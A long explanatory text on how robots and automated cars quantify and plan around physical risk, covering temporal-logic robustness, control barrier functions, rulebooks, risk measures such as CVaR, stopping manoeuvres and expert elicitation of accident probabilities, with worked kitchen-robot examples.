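The robustness is 0.04 m, so the path satisfies the rule by 4 cm. If the bowl had come to within 12 cm at the two-second mark, the robustness would have been −0.03 m, meaning the path violated the rule by 3 cm. A planner can use robustness to choose the path with the larger margin when two paths satisfy the rule, or the one with the smaller violation when both break it.

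The score reflects only the measured distances. If the arm can move 30 cm in a second, the bowl could have dipped to 5.5 cm from the hob and come back between the third and fourth readings. The score also ignores how long the bowl stays close, so a bowl that stands 19 cm from the hob all afternoon also scores 0.04 m. Other scores, for timing, measure how much earlier or later events could happen before the verdict changes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several of these timing scores.

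Robustness is not a risk value, because it includes neither the likelihood nor the severity of an accident. A four-centimetre margin may be enough for a thick chopping board but too little for a thin plastic bag. The closest approach is still a useful input to a risk function because, if the likelihood of an accident falls with distance, the risk on the path is highest at that point.

For two rules joined by "and", the robustness is the lower of the two scores. If the scores have different units, the engineer has to rescale them first. For example, with 0.04 m of clearance from the hob and 3 degrees of tilt left before the soup spills, the lower number is 0.04, but the soup may be the more urgent problem.

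The extra expressiveness also makes planning harder. For linear temporal logic, a program can generally search a graph of discrete situations to determine whether any plan satisfies a formula. Tumova and colleagues point out that the corresponding problem for signal temporal logic is generally undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case.

### Obeying the rule now and a second later

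A robot can obey the 15 cm rule now and already be certain to break it. Suppose the arm carries the bowl straight towards the hob at 0.5 m/s and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. The bowl is 20 cm away, so the rule holds with 5 cm to spare. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 12.5 cm. Even with full braking, the bowl stops 7.5 cm from the hob.

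*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the *constraint set*, which contains every state that obeys the rules now, from the smaller set of safe states. The smaller set must be *forward invariant*, which means that once the system is inside the set, it stays inside. If the controller can choose among actions, each state in the set needs only one permitted action that keeps the system there.

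For the arm, the engineer can obtain such a set by adding the stopping distance to the rule:

b = distance − 0.15 − speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

The arm is in the safe set when b is at least 0. At 20 cm and 0.5 m/s, b is −0.075 m, so the bowl will overshoot by 7.5 cm. At that speed, the arm has to start braking while the bowl is at least 27.5 cm away.

A function like b is a *control barrier function* if, from every state in the safe set, the controller can choose an action that limits how fast b falls. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the condition for a robot that acts in steps:

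b(next) − b(now) ≥ −α(b(now))

Here α is an increasing function that is zero at zero and never larger than its input. If α(b) is one fifth of b, the barrier value may fall by at most 20% per step. From 10 cm it can fall to 8 cm, then 6.4 cm, then about 5.1 cm, but it can never become negative. A *safety filter* checks each action the planner proposes against this condition and replaces any that fails with the closest action that meets it.

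The automated car's following distance shows how much braking limits matter. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the drivers' rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h, which is 1.8 times the speed in m/s. The first simulation set no limit on the force at the wheels, so the car kept to the rule, but only by exceeding typical comfort limits on acceleration.

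Suppose a car that can brake at 3 m/s² is travelling at 22 m/s, 41 m behind another moving at a steady 10 m/s. The rule requires a gap of 39.6 m, so the car obeys it. After one second of full braking, the car has slowed to 19 m/s and the required gap is 34.2 m, but the actual gap is only 30.5 m. To obey the rule throughout, the car would have had to start braking about 47 m behind, and earlier still if the vehicle ahead might also brake. Ames and colleagues derived two barrier functions that account for limited braking. One gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. The other has a much simpler formula but is more conservative, so it rules out some gaps that are safe.

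Brunke and colleagues used barrier functions to enforce the household rules that GPT-4o had proposed. They drew a smooth boundary around each forbidden region, such as the space above a laptop, and chose a smaller α near some objects to make the robot arm more cautious. In a scene with a laptop and books, a person steered the arm by remote control while it held a lit candle. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 65% of time steps. A filter that prevented only collisions and joint-limit violations reduced this to 51%, and the full filter reduced it to zero. In a real kitchen, a robot followed movements it had learned, and the full filter stopped it from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove.

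Those zeros mean that the arm obeyed the constraints it had, but they don't show whether the language model missed a hazard. The objects in the scenes also stood still unless the robot moved them. Brunke and colleagues assumed that they could set the speed of each joint directly, so they left the stopping distance out of their barrier functions, although a heavy, fast arm would need it.

Finding a barrier function is often the hard part, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes two alternatives. *Reachability analysis* starts from the states that break the rule and works backwards to find every state from which the system cannot avoid them. It usually gives a close approximation of the largest safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if a backup plan leads from the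 resulting state to a small region known to be safe, such as an arm at rest above the worktop. This avoids computing the whole safe set but requires more computation while the robot is moving.

All three methods depend on an accurate model of how the system moves and on a limit on how strongly anything else can disturb it. If a person pushes the bowl towards the hob harder than the engineer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

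### When two rules conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. Suppose the robot is holding the bowl beside the hob when someone rests a hand on the worktop, 20 cm from the hob. The bowl should be at least 15 cm from the hob and at least 10 cm from the hand. If the robot can only move the bowl along the line between the hob and the hand, it cannot satisfy both rules. A planner that treats them as hard constraints finds no plan, even though the robot must still keep the bowl somewhere.

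One remedy is to let the planner break a constraint and have it minimise the total shortfall, or a weighted version of it. Another is to maximise the robustness of the two rules joined by "and", which puts the bowl 12.5 cm from the hob and 7.5 cm from the hand, 2.5 cm short of each limit. An engineer who joins the rules this way has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to give a centimetre of shortfall the same weight near the hob as near a person.

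*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, which were developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Rules can use different units. A speed-limit rule might measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people might measure the energy transferred to the person's body. No outcome is ruled out, because a car that faces only bad options must still choose the least bad one.

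The designer then ranks the rules, and may give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes "maintain clearance from pedestrians for all times" among its example rules, alongside ordinary aims such as reaching the goal.

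In the kitchen example, if the designer ranks the hand rule above the hob rule, the bowl ends up 10 cm from each. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, the rulebook doesn't rank that position above or below one 15 cm from the hob and 5 cm from the hand. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful where designers don't care about the choice, but in this case they should care.

A complete ranking leaves fewer such gaps, but the smallest improvement on a higher rule then outweighs any loss on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* applies such a ranking to rules written in that logic. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a new rule at the bottom of the ranking preserves all the earlier preferences between outcomes. But a rule for a newly discovered fire hazard probably belongs near the top, where it can reverse them.

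The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule a *risk measure*, which reduces the uncertain violations to one number, and a threshold:

violation used for ranking = max(risk − threshold, 0)

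All plans below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so a tiny improvement on a high-ranking rule no longer decides everything.

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9% chance that a pedestrian crosses if the car slows down at all, thinking that it is giving way, and a 1% chance that one does so only if it brakes hard. Avoiding a collision ranks highest, followed by keeping to the lane. Helping traffic to flow and keeping passengers comfortable come last, with no ranking between them. The collision rule measures the square of the speed at impact, and the table uses the average of this value over the possible cases as the risk.

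| Action | Chance of collision | Collision risk | Distance out of lane (m) | Traffic flow violation | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently carries almost eight times the collision risk of keeping going. It reduces the squared speed at impact from 225 to 175 but makes a collision ten times as likely. A planner that ignored the car's effect on the pedestrians would miss this increase in risk.

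With every threshold at 0, braking hard and moving sideways do best on the collision rule. The planner then chooses braking hard because it keeps to the lane, despite its poor results on the lower-ranked rules for traffic flow and comfort. If the designer tolerates 1 m out of lane, the planner chooses moving sideways instead. If the designer accepts a collision risk of 0.225, the planner chooses to keep going, because that breaks no other rule. Under other risk measures, such as the worst case, slowing down gently can be the best choice.

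The rules are ranked the same way in each case, so the choice of action depends on thresholds and risk measures that somebody has to justify. The rulebook still makes the reason for each choice easy to trace. A regulator who objects to the car driving past at full speed can see that the designer accepted a collision risk of 0.225, and can dispute that figure.

Planning algorithms for rulebooks already exist, but Wongpiromsarn points out that they work only with average risk and with rules whose violations add up along the path. The kitchen rule does not have this form if its violation is measured by the bowl's closest approach to the hob, because the closest approaches on two stretches of a path can't be meaningfully added. To use these algorithms, an engineer could instead measure how many seconds the bowl spends within 15 cm of the hob, but a second at 14 cm would then count as much as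 a second touching the plate.

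## How does a planner use risk values to choose a plan?

In 2010 Ertle and colleagues turned every danger into a risk value, added these values to the length of the plan, and used a standard route-finding algorithm to find the plan with the lowest total. This is simpler than using a rulebook, which compares plans one rule at a time.

As described earlier, the planner predicts the situations that its actions could lead to and gives each one a risk value. It then searches this network of possible futures for the cheapest route to the goal, where

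cost of an action = 1 + risk value of the resulting situation, in per cent

The planner scores each plan by adding the number of actions to all the risk values along the way. It searches with Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps extending the lowest-scoring partial plan so far. Once that plan reaches the goal, no other plan can have a lower score, because adding an action never lowers the score.

Suppose a bowl on a warm plate has the risk values used earlier, 0.08 for vapour and 0.02 for fire, which add up to 10%. If each percentage point of risk counts as one step, putting the bowl on a hob three steps away gives a total of 13. A worktop nine steps away carries no risk and gives a total of 9, so the robot takes the bowl to the worktop.

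### The look-ahead margin

A plan can pass so close to a dangerous situation that a single wrong action would cause an accident, even though every situation in the plan has a risk value of zero. Ertle and colleagues therefore spread risk backwards from a dangerous situation to those from which the robot could reach it by mistake. The *look-ahead margin* n is the number of wrong actions the planner allows for.

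To calculate the spread, they assume that the robot picks each action at random. The matrix M has one row and one column for every situation. If a situation has three allowed actions, its row contains 1/3 under each of the three situations they lead to. Multiplying M by itself n times gives the probability of being in each situation after n random actions. With the risk values in a column R:

risk after n random actions = Mⁿ × R

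Suppose one of three actions in a situation is fatal, with a risk value of 100%. One random error then carries a risk of 1/3, or 33%. In a neighbouring situation, one of three actions leads to the first situation and the other two lead well away from danger. Two random errors in a row carry a risk of 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. With a margin of only one action, the neighbouring situation has a risk of zero, because a single error there cannot be fatal.

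Mⁿ describes where the robot is after exactly n actions, but the planner needs the probability of an accident at any point within n actions. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines this second probability step by step. It is 1 if the system is already in the target state (here, an accident). Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities of reaching the target from each possible next state with one fewer step left, weighted by how likely each next state is.

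The two calculations agree only if accidents are *absorbing*, meaning that the system never leaves an accident state. Suppose one of three actions is fatal, one is harmless and one leads to a place where one action in four is fatal. The risk within two actions is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 42%. If the matrix drops the robots that died on the first action, only the second term remains and the risk appears to be 8%. A longer margin would then make a dangerous spot look safer. Ertle and colleagues avoided this by making death an absorbing state.

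A plastic bowl on a hot plate is harder to treat this way because the robot can remove the bowl again. If it does so on the second action, M² × R does not account for the time the bowl spent on the plate. An engineer would have to model the fire itself as an absorbing state or add up the risk at each step.

If a margin has zero risk, no sequence of n allowed actions can cause an accident, provided that accidents are absorbing and the network is complete. Non-zero values are less informative because they don't reflect how often the robot errs. The 33% risk beside the fatal spot overstates the danger for a robot that errs once in a thousand actions. The figure also depends on how many actions the engineer has listed, so adding a fourth, harmless action, such as turning the robot's head, would reduce it to 25%.

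### The acid and the emerald

Ertle and colleagues tested the planner in an arcade game. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a grid and has to reach an exit in the lower right, moving up, down, left or right. Acid covers three fields of the grid along the direct route. The single safety principle gives a risk value of 1 whenever the agent shares a field with something deadly.

The direct route takes five steps and the planner's detour takes nine. The risk values that Ertle published for each field allow a comparison of their costs:

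| Look-ahead margin | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| One action | 88 | 9 |
| Two actions | 129 | 37 |

Without a margin, the planner would send the agent along the edge of the acid, since the plan never includes stepping in. A margin of one action is enough to give the detour a lower cost than the edge route. With a margin of two, the detour has a peak risk of 11.1%, and its cost of 37 consists of nine steps and about 28 points of risk. The agent cannot get further from the acid because a ledge above the starting point narrows the passage.

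The next version of the example adds a monster that moves from side to side and an emerald worth collecting, which increases the network from 23 situations to 816. With a margin of one action, the agent can fetch the emerald and leave without any risk in 30 steps. With a margin of two, the best plan takes 42 steps, with a peak risk of 37.5% and a cost of 111. Of those steps, 17 are the agent's moves and 25 are the monster's, because the agent waits for the monster to reach the left corner before passing it.

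The plan to leave without the emerald had a cost of 22 and no risk. Ertle concluded that the planner could choose to get the emerald if it was worth at least 89 points. By the same reasoning, a large enough reward can justify any risk, so Ertle and colleagues also wanted a maximum risk that no benefit could override.

The game shows that the method works as intended when the planner's model includes every hazard and predicts every move correctly. The agent keeps its distance and waits for the monster, and anyone can recalculate the risk values behind these choices. But the model follows the same rules as the game, so the experiment can't show what happens when a prediction is wrong.

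Prediction errors do more harm in planning than you would expect from their average size. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, points out that a search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares thousands of plans picks the one that scores best, and a plan may score well only because the model has underestimated its danger.

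### From the game to household hazards

Ertle's later experiments used household objects. In the first, a simulated robot carried a coffee bowl along a fixed path past a power plug, a cooking plate and a hairdryer that someone had put down. A separate program scored ten successive situations using four principles and added the scores, but the robot did not react to them.

Under those rules, a plastic bowl of coffee one square from both the hairdryer and the plate scores 0.6 for electric shock, 0.4 for melting and a combined 0.1 for the two possible collisions. The total of 1.1 is higher than the score for the worst accident happening with certainty. Adding the scores makes sense if the harms are separate, as a burn and a broken cup might be, but not if two hazards would cause the same loss, such as the house burning down. Ertle described the numbers as unrealistic and meant only to demonstrate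 the program.

A second simulation accounted for uncertainty about what the robot was holding. The recognition system might give a 90% probability to a metal watering can, 7% to a plastic one and 2% to a petrol can. The remaining 1% stood for an unknown object, which the rules treated as lethal. Weighted by its probability, the unknown object contributes a risk of 0.01. Ertle reports a risk of about 0.005 for bringing a salad bowl near the stove, so a small doubt about an object's identity can add more risk than a known hazard.

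The third experiment used a small wheeled robot on a grid of 15 by 10 squares, watched by an overhead camera. Boxes with printed markers represented a person, a cooking plate, a power plug and other objects. The robot had no gripper, so the experimenter placed its cargo on top. It replanned about once a second. The planner scored plans by subtracting 0.1 for each move and between 0 and 1 for risk, and adding 2 for reaching the goal. It also excluded every situation with a risk of 0.1 or more.

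That risk threshold turns each risk function into a minimum distance. With Ertle's figures, the plastic coffee bowl had to stay more than two squares from the cooking plate, and flammable cleaning solvent had to stay about seven squares away. The robot kept these distances even though no one had programmed them directly. When the experimenter placed a person and a power plug so that every route for the coffee was too risky, the robot found no plan. It found one after the experimenter moved the objects.

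The robot passed close to the person while carrying the solvent. Its database listed the solvent as toxic, but no principle linked toxic substances to people. The experiment demonstrates planning with sensors and moving parts, but it does not estimate how often such a robot would prevent an accident.

### What is a step worth?

The cost formula treats one extra step as equal to one percentage point of risk. In the earlier example, the robot takes the bowl to a worktop nine steps away. If the worktop were 14 steps away, the robot would put the bowl on the warm plate, because 14 is more than 13.

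In the game, one step counts as much as one percentage point of risk, which for a severity of 1 is a 1% chance of the worst accident. If that accident is a house fire costing €200,000, a step is worth €2,000. Few householders would pay that to save a robot one step. Ertle and colleagues describe the formula as a very safety-oriented example, but they don't explain this exchange rate. For Ertle's wheeled robot, a move counted as much as ten percentage points of risk, ten times the rate in the game.

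The planner's choice also depends on how finely the engineer divides actions into steps. If the worktop route takes nine steps and someone splits each into two, the route counts as 18 steps and the planner chooses the hob instead, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. An engineer can fix this by measuring the time or energy a plan uses instead of counting its actions. The engineer still has to justify the weight given to risk, and can't do so when the risk values come from random errors that the robot is unlikely to make.

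### One situation or the whole plan?

A cap on risk avoids having to weigh risk against other goals, but an engineer has to decide what to cap. In Ertle's robot, the cap applied to the risk of each situation. This is easy to enforce, since the planner removes the situations that exceed the cap and searches the rest.

Suppose a planner rejects any plan that has a step with more than a 5% chance of an accident. It would accept a plan with ten steps that each carry an independent 1% chance, for a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. It would reject a plan with one step at 8% and no other risk, even though that plan is safer. If the cap applied to the whole plan instead, a 5% cap would reject both plans, and a 9% cap would accept only the safer one.

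The planner can add the ten risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival. By Boole's inequality, the sum is never too low. Here it is 10%, which is slightly too high if the risks are independent. The sum can be much too high if they are correlated. For example, if all ten steps are dangerous only when a certain plate is on, and there is a 1% chance of that, the total risk may be only 1%. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) treats the sum as a conservative baseline because it neglects such correlations.

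The sum covers only the moments that the planner checks. As *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) points out, a collision may happen between two of them, so the calculated risk can still be too low.

To enforce a cap on the whole plan's risk, the planner can divide it among the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this *risk allocation*. With a 5% cap and ten steps, equal shares allow 0.5% each. If squeezing past the hob carries a 3% risk, equal shares rule it out. But if the other nine steps need only 0.1% each, the total is 3.9% and the plan stays within the cap. A good planner therefore allows more risk on the steps where doing so saves the most effort.

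Capping a plan's total risk makes the search harder. When minimizing time, Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the fastest route to each situation, and that route may already have used up the risk allowance, so the planner has to keep slower, safer routes as well. A cap per plan also doesn't limit the risk that builds up over many plans. A robot that makes twenty plans a day can stay under the cap every time and still start a fire within the month. How low to set a cap, and over what period, is a separate question.

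### Expected cost, worst case and the tail

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an average, so the planner treats a small certain loss like a rare disaster with the same average. Other measures treat them differently. Suppose a robot has two places to put the dishes, with these invented outcomes:

- *Beside the hob:* a 95% chance of no damage, a 4.9% chance of a warped bowl (€20) and a 0.1% chance of a fire (€20,000).
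- *Across a cluttered room:* an 80% chance of no damage and a 20% chance of broken dishes (€150).

The *expected cost* is the average cost, weighted by probability. The *worst case* is the highest possible cost, however unlikely. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given amount, here allowing at most a 5% chance of exceeding €100. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost in a given share of the worst outcomes, here 5%.

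| Measure | Beside the hob | Across the room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | €21 | €30 | Hob |
| Worst case | €20,000 | €150 | Room |
| Chance of exceeding €100 | 0.1% | 20% | Hob |
| CVaR, worst 5% | €420 | €150 | Room |

For the hob, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the warped bowl and the fire. They contribute €0.98 and €20 to the average, and dividing the sum by 0.05 gives about €420. The chance constraint rejects the broken dishes but accepts the fire. It would accept the fire even if it cost €20 million, because the constraint limits only how often the cost exceeds €100, not by how much.

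According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a rescue robot that plans for the worst case may find no path through rubble, while one that plans for the average case may take a route that ends its mission. CVaR, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, lies between these extremes. It equals the expected cost when the share is 100% and approaches the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero.

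Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose criteria for choosing a measure. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and ask what rules would make the deposit sensible. They arrive at six:

- If one plan costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- A certain extra cost of €10 raises the deposit by €10.
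- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two tasks together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If the costs of two tasks always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Two plans with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. A popular alternative, the average plus the variance, satisfies only the last. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so the first is never worse. But the first controller's costs vary more, so its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, and a robot using this measure would choose the second.

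*Value at risk*, the measure behind chance constraints, breaks the fourth rule. It is the smallest amount that the cost has at most a chosen chance, say 5%, of exceeding. If two bowls on separate hobs each have an independent 4% chance of causing a fire, a robot that assessed them separately would calculate a value at risk of zero for each. But the chance of at least one fire is 7.8%, so the value at risk for both bowls together is the cost of one fire.

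The six rules exclude bad measures but leave a broad class to choose from, including any weighted average of CVaRs taken over different shares of outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone consider expected cost reasonable when extreme losses are known not to occur, and worst-case planning reasonable for low-level tasks such as following a path. They accept chance constraints for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. Wang and Chapman (2021) add in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that worst-case planning requires that the limits on possible disturbances be reliable and not shift unexpectedly, and that the resulting plan not be too cautious to use.

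Putting the bowl beside the hob carries a small chance of a very large loss, so CVaR suits it better than an average. But CVaR depends heavily on the probability of that loss. If the chance of fire is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, with the warped bowl making up the rest of the 5%, the CVaR falls from €420 to €60 and beside the hob becomes the better place for the bowl. The right probability is hard to know, and experts often have to estimate it without accident records.

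When a plan has several steps, CVaR can also lead a robot to reject it at the start even though the robot would accept it later, whatever it found along the way. Suppose the robot accepts a plan if the worst two-thirds of outcomes cost no more than €10 on average. On its way it will find the kitchen door open or closed, with equal probability. If the door is open, the plan costs exactly €10. If it is closed, the plan costs €20, €0 or €0 with equal probability, and the worst two outcomes average €10. The plan is acceptable either way. But before the robot has seen the door, there are six equally likely outcomes (€20, €10, €10, €10, €0 and €0), and the worst four average €12.50, so the robot rejects the plan.

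Majumdar and Pavone avoid this inconsistency by applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the plan. The risk is then €10 for each state of the door, and therefore €10 for the whole plan. However, the final number is no longer the average of any identifiable group of outcomes, so it is harder to explain to a householder or a regulator.

### Stopping is also an action

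Ertle's wheeled robot stayed where it was when it found no acceptable plan. Keeping still can be unsafe, though, for example when a robot is holding a plastic bowl above a hot plate.

Engineers of automated cars have met the same problem. When such a car can no longer drive itself, regulations require it to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by stopping in its lane or on the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is the least risky state available, which may still be unsafe. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind. If a remote operator tries to move it, the connection may fail, the damaged car may swerve into the next lane, or other drivers may not expect it to move. Sometimes leaving the car there and moving it are both unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself in places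 where it could not stop at an acceptable risk.

Stops can also harm people outside the traffic lane. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents from public records and news reports. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin in 2026, an automated car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. These incidents don't show how often stopping is the wrong choice, because nobody reports the stops that prevented a crash.

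The opposite mistake, moving when the car should stay still, can be worse. In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise told regulators that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward. In its recall notice for 950 vehicles, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

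No fixed rule, such as "stop" or "clear the road", would have been right in all of these cases. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" unless the vehicle has first analysed its surroundings.

The 2010 planner can handle stopping if the engineer adds "wait" to the list of actions. Waiting leads to a new situation a moment later, with its own risk value. Suppose a robot is holding the bowl beside a hot hob, and help will arrive after ten steps. Each step of waiting carries an independent 2% chance of an accident, so waiting carries a total risk of 18%. Moving away takes one step past the hottest part of the plate, at 8% risk, followed by nine steps without risk. The cost formula gives 30 for waiting and 18 for moving away, so the planner moves the bowl.

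A cap of 5% per situation would forbid that move and leave the robot beside the hob. Ertle partly addressed this by letting a robot already in a hazardous situation move to the neighbouring situation with the lowest risk. In one test, the experimenter gave the robot a toy-sized box representing a gun while a person was on the grid. The risk was above the threshold in every square, and the robot retreated to the corner furthest from the person.

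Ertle acknowledged that this rule can trap a robot. The robot beside the hob would stay there, because staying carries a 2% risk and the next step carries an 8% risk. To find the way out, it has to compare the total risk of waiting with the total risk of leaving over the same period.

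## How can experts supply a risk value when there are no accident data?

In the last section, lowering the chance of a fire from 0.1% to 0.01% changed where the robot should put the dishes. An engineer is unlikely to find enough accident records to estimate this chance, because too few household robots have put plastic bowls beside hot plates. Ertle therefore proposes asking experts.

### What the experts have to estimate

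In the fire principle, the likelihood is a curve that depends only on the distance between the bowl and the plate. The experts have to supply enough points to fix the curve's shape, and one number for the severity. The toxic vapour principle needs another curve and another severity number.

Each additional input multiplies the number of estimates an expert has to give. Covering seven distances takes seven estimates of the likelihood, but if the engineer also wants to know how it changes over five exposure times, the expert has to give 35.

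Voos and Ertle first tried to let experts describe risk in words instead of numbers. Their 2009 design used fuzzy logic, which computes with words that can apply to a degree. An expert writes rules such as "if the object is a person and the distance is small, the physical risk is high". The grades of risk are "zero", "small", "medium", "large" and "very large", and they cover overlapping ranges on a scale from 0 to 1.

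Suppose a distance of 6 cm counts as "near" to a degree of 0.6 and as "some way off" to a degree of 0.4, and the rules assign these risks of 0.75 and 0.25. One common way to combine them is a weighted average, which here is 0.55. Experts may find such rules easier to write than probabilities, but someone still has to decide where a "large" risk lies on the scale. The 0.55 is also not a probability, so trials can't show that it is wrong, and adding it up over ten steps doesn't give a planner the chance of an accident.

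### Three questions and a list of evidence

Ertle's later work builds on a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they split the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the set of all such triplets. In a safety principle, the premise describes what can happen, and the two factors of the risk function give its likelihood and consequences.

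Kaplan and Garrick also separate two ideas that people often call "probability". A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of bowls that catch fire when someone puts 1,000 of them against a hot plate. It has a definite value even if nobody ever runs the trials. A *probability*, in their usage, measures how confident someone is, given what they know. If an expert says only that 100 bowls would catch fire, readers can't tell whether the expert is certain or guessing. An expert who is unsure can show this by giving a range, such as a 90% probability that between 20 and 300 of the 1,000 bowls would catch fire.

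In Kaplan (1997), *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the advice is never to ask experts for their opinions at all. The analyst should ask what evidence they have, write down what happened separately from how anyone interprets it, and work through the list until the group accepts it. Bayes' theorem then turns the list into probabilities, one item at a time:

new probability of A = old probability of A × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (overall probability of the evidence)

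Suppose the experts start with three possible frequencies of fire for a bowl touching the plate, 1%, 10% and 30%, and consider them equally likely. One expert reports a laboratory test in which one bowl out of ten caught fire. Another reports ten further tests without a fire.

| Possible frequency | At the start | After 1 fire in 10 tests | After 10 more tests without a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 15% | 37% |
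| 10% | 33% | 65% | 61% |
| 30% | 33% | 20% | 2% |

This procedure has the advantage of counting each piece of evidence only once. If five experts have all read about the same laboratory test, averaging their opinions counts the test five times, but Kaplan's list includes it once.

Kaplan argues that the resulting probabilities depend on the evidence, not on anyone's personality. This is easiest to accept for repeated tests, where the formula for the probability of each result is well known, but most evidence about a new robot is less direct. Suppose an expert reports that the plastic melts well below the temperature at which it ignites. Someone has to judge how probable that finding would be if 10% of bowls burned, compared with if 1% did, and two experts may judge this differently. Someone also has to choose the starting probabilities, which matter most when there is little evidence.

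### Five experts and a hot plate

Ertle presents the next step as similar to Kaplan's approach, but it asks experts for estimates rather than evidence. They imagine a plastic bowl near a cooking plate and estimate in how many of 1,000 trials the house would catch fire. They should assume that the plate is on, the plastic may be a kind that softens in heat, and conditions are bad, with other objects nearby, the extractor hood running and wooden kitchen units.

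The answers below are Ertle's own illustrative figures, not the results of a survey:

| Distance | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Mean | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.184 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| 5 cm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 7.5 cm | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
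| 10 cm | 0.002 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.010 |
| 12.5 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00095 |
| 15 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To err on the side of caution, Ertle uses the upper limit instead of the mean. At contact, the mean is 0.10. The five answers differ from it by 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.05. Squaring these differences, adding them and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0025, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.05. The limit is then

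upper limit = mean + 3.747 × standard deviation / √5 = 0.10 + 3.747 × 0.05 / √5 = 0.184

The factor 3.747 comes from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. Using it means assuming that the experts' answers follow a bell curve. Ertle sets the severity of a house fire to 1, so the risk value at contact is also 0.184.

Using the upper limits instead of the means makes the robot somewhat more careful. If the robot accepts risk values up to 0.01 and the engineer draws straight lines between the points, the robot can put the bowl about 8 cm from the plate when it uses the means, but must leave about 10 cm when it uses the upper limits.

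The 99% limit applies only to the average opinion of experts like these five, not to the true probability of a fire. If the engineer asked 100 experts and their answers were spread in the same way, the limit at contact would fall from 0.184 to about 0.11. It would fall because the average opinion would be known more precisely, even though the experts knew no more about fires.

The formula does not correct a mistake that all the experts share. If it halves every expert's estimate of the probability, the mistake also halves the mean, the standard deviation and the limit. The calculation counts agreement as a sign of accuracy, but experts may agree because they had the same training.

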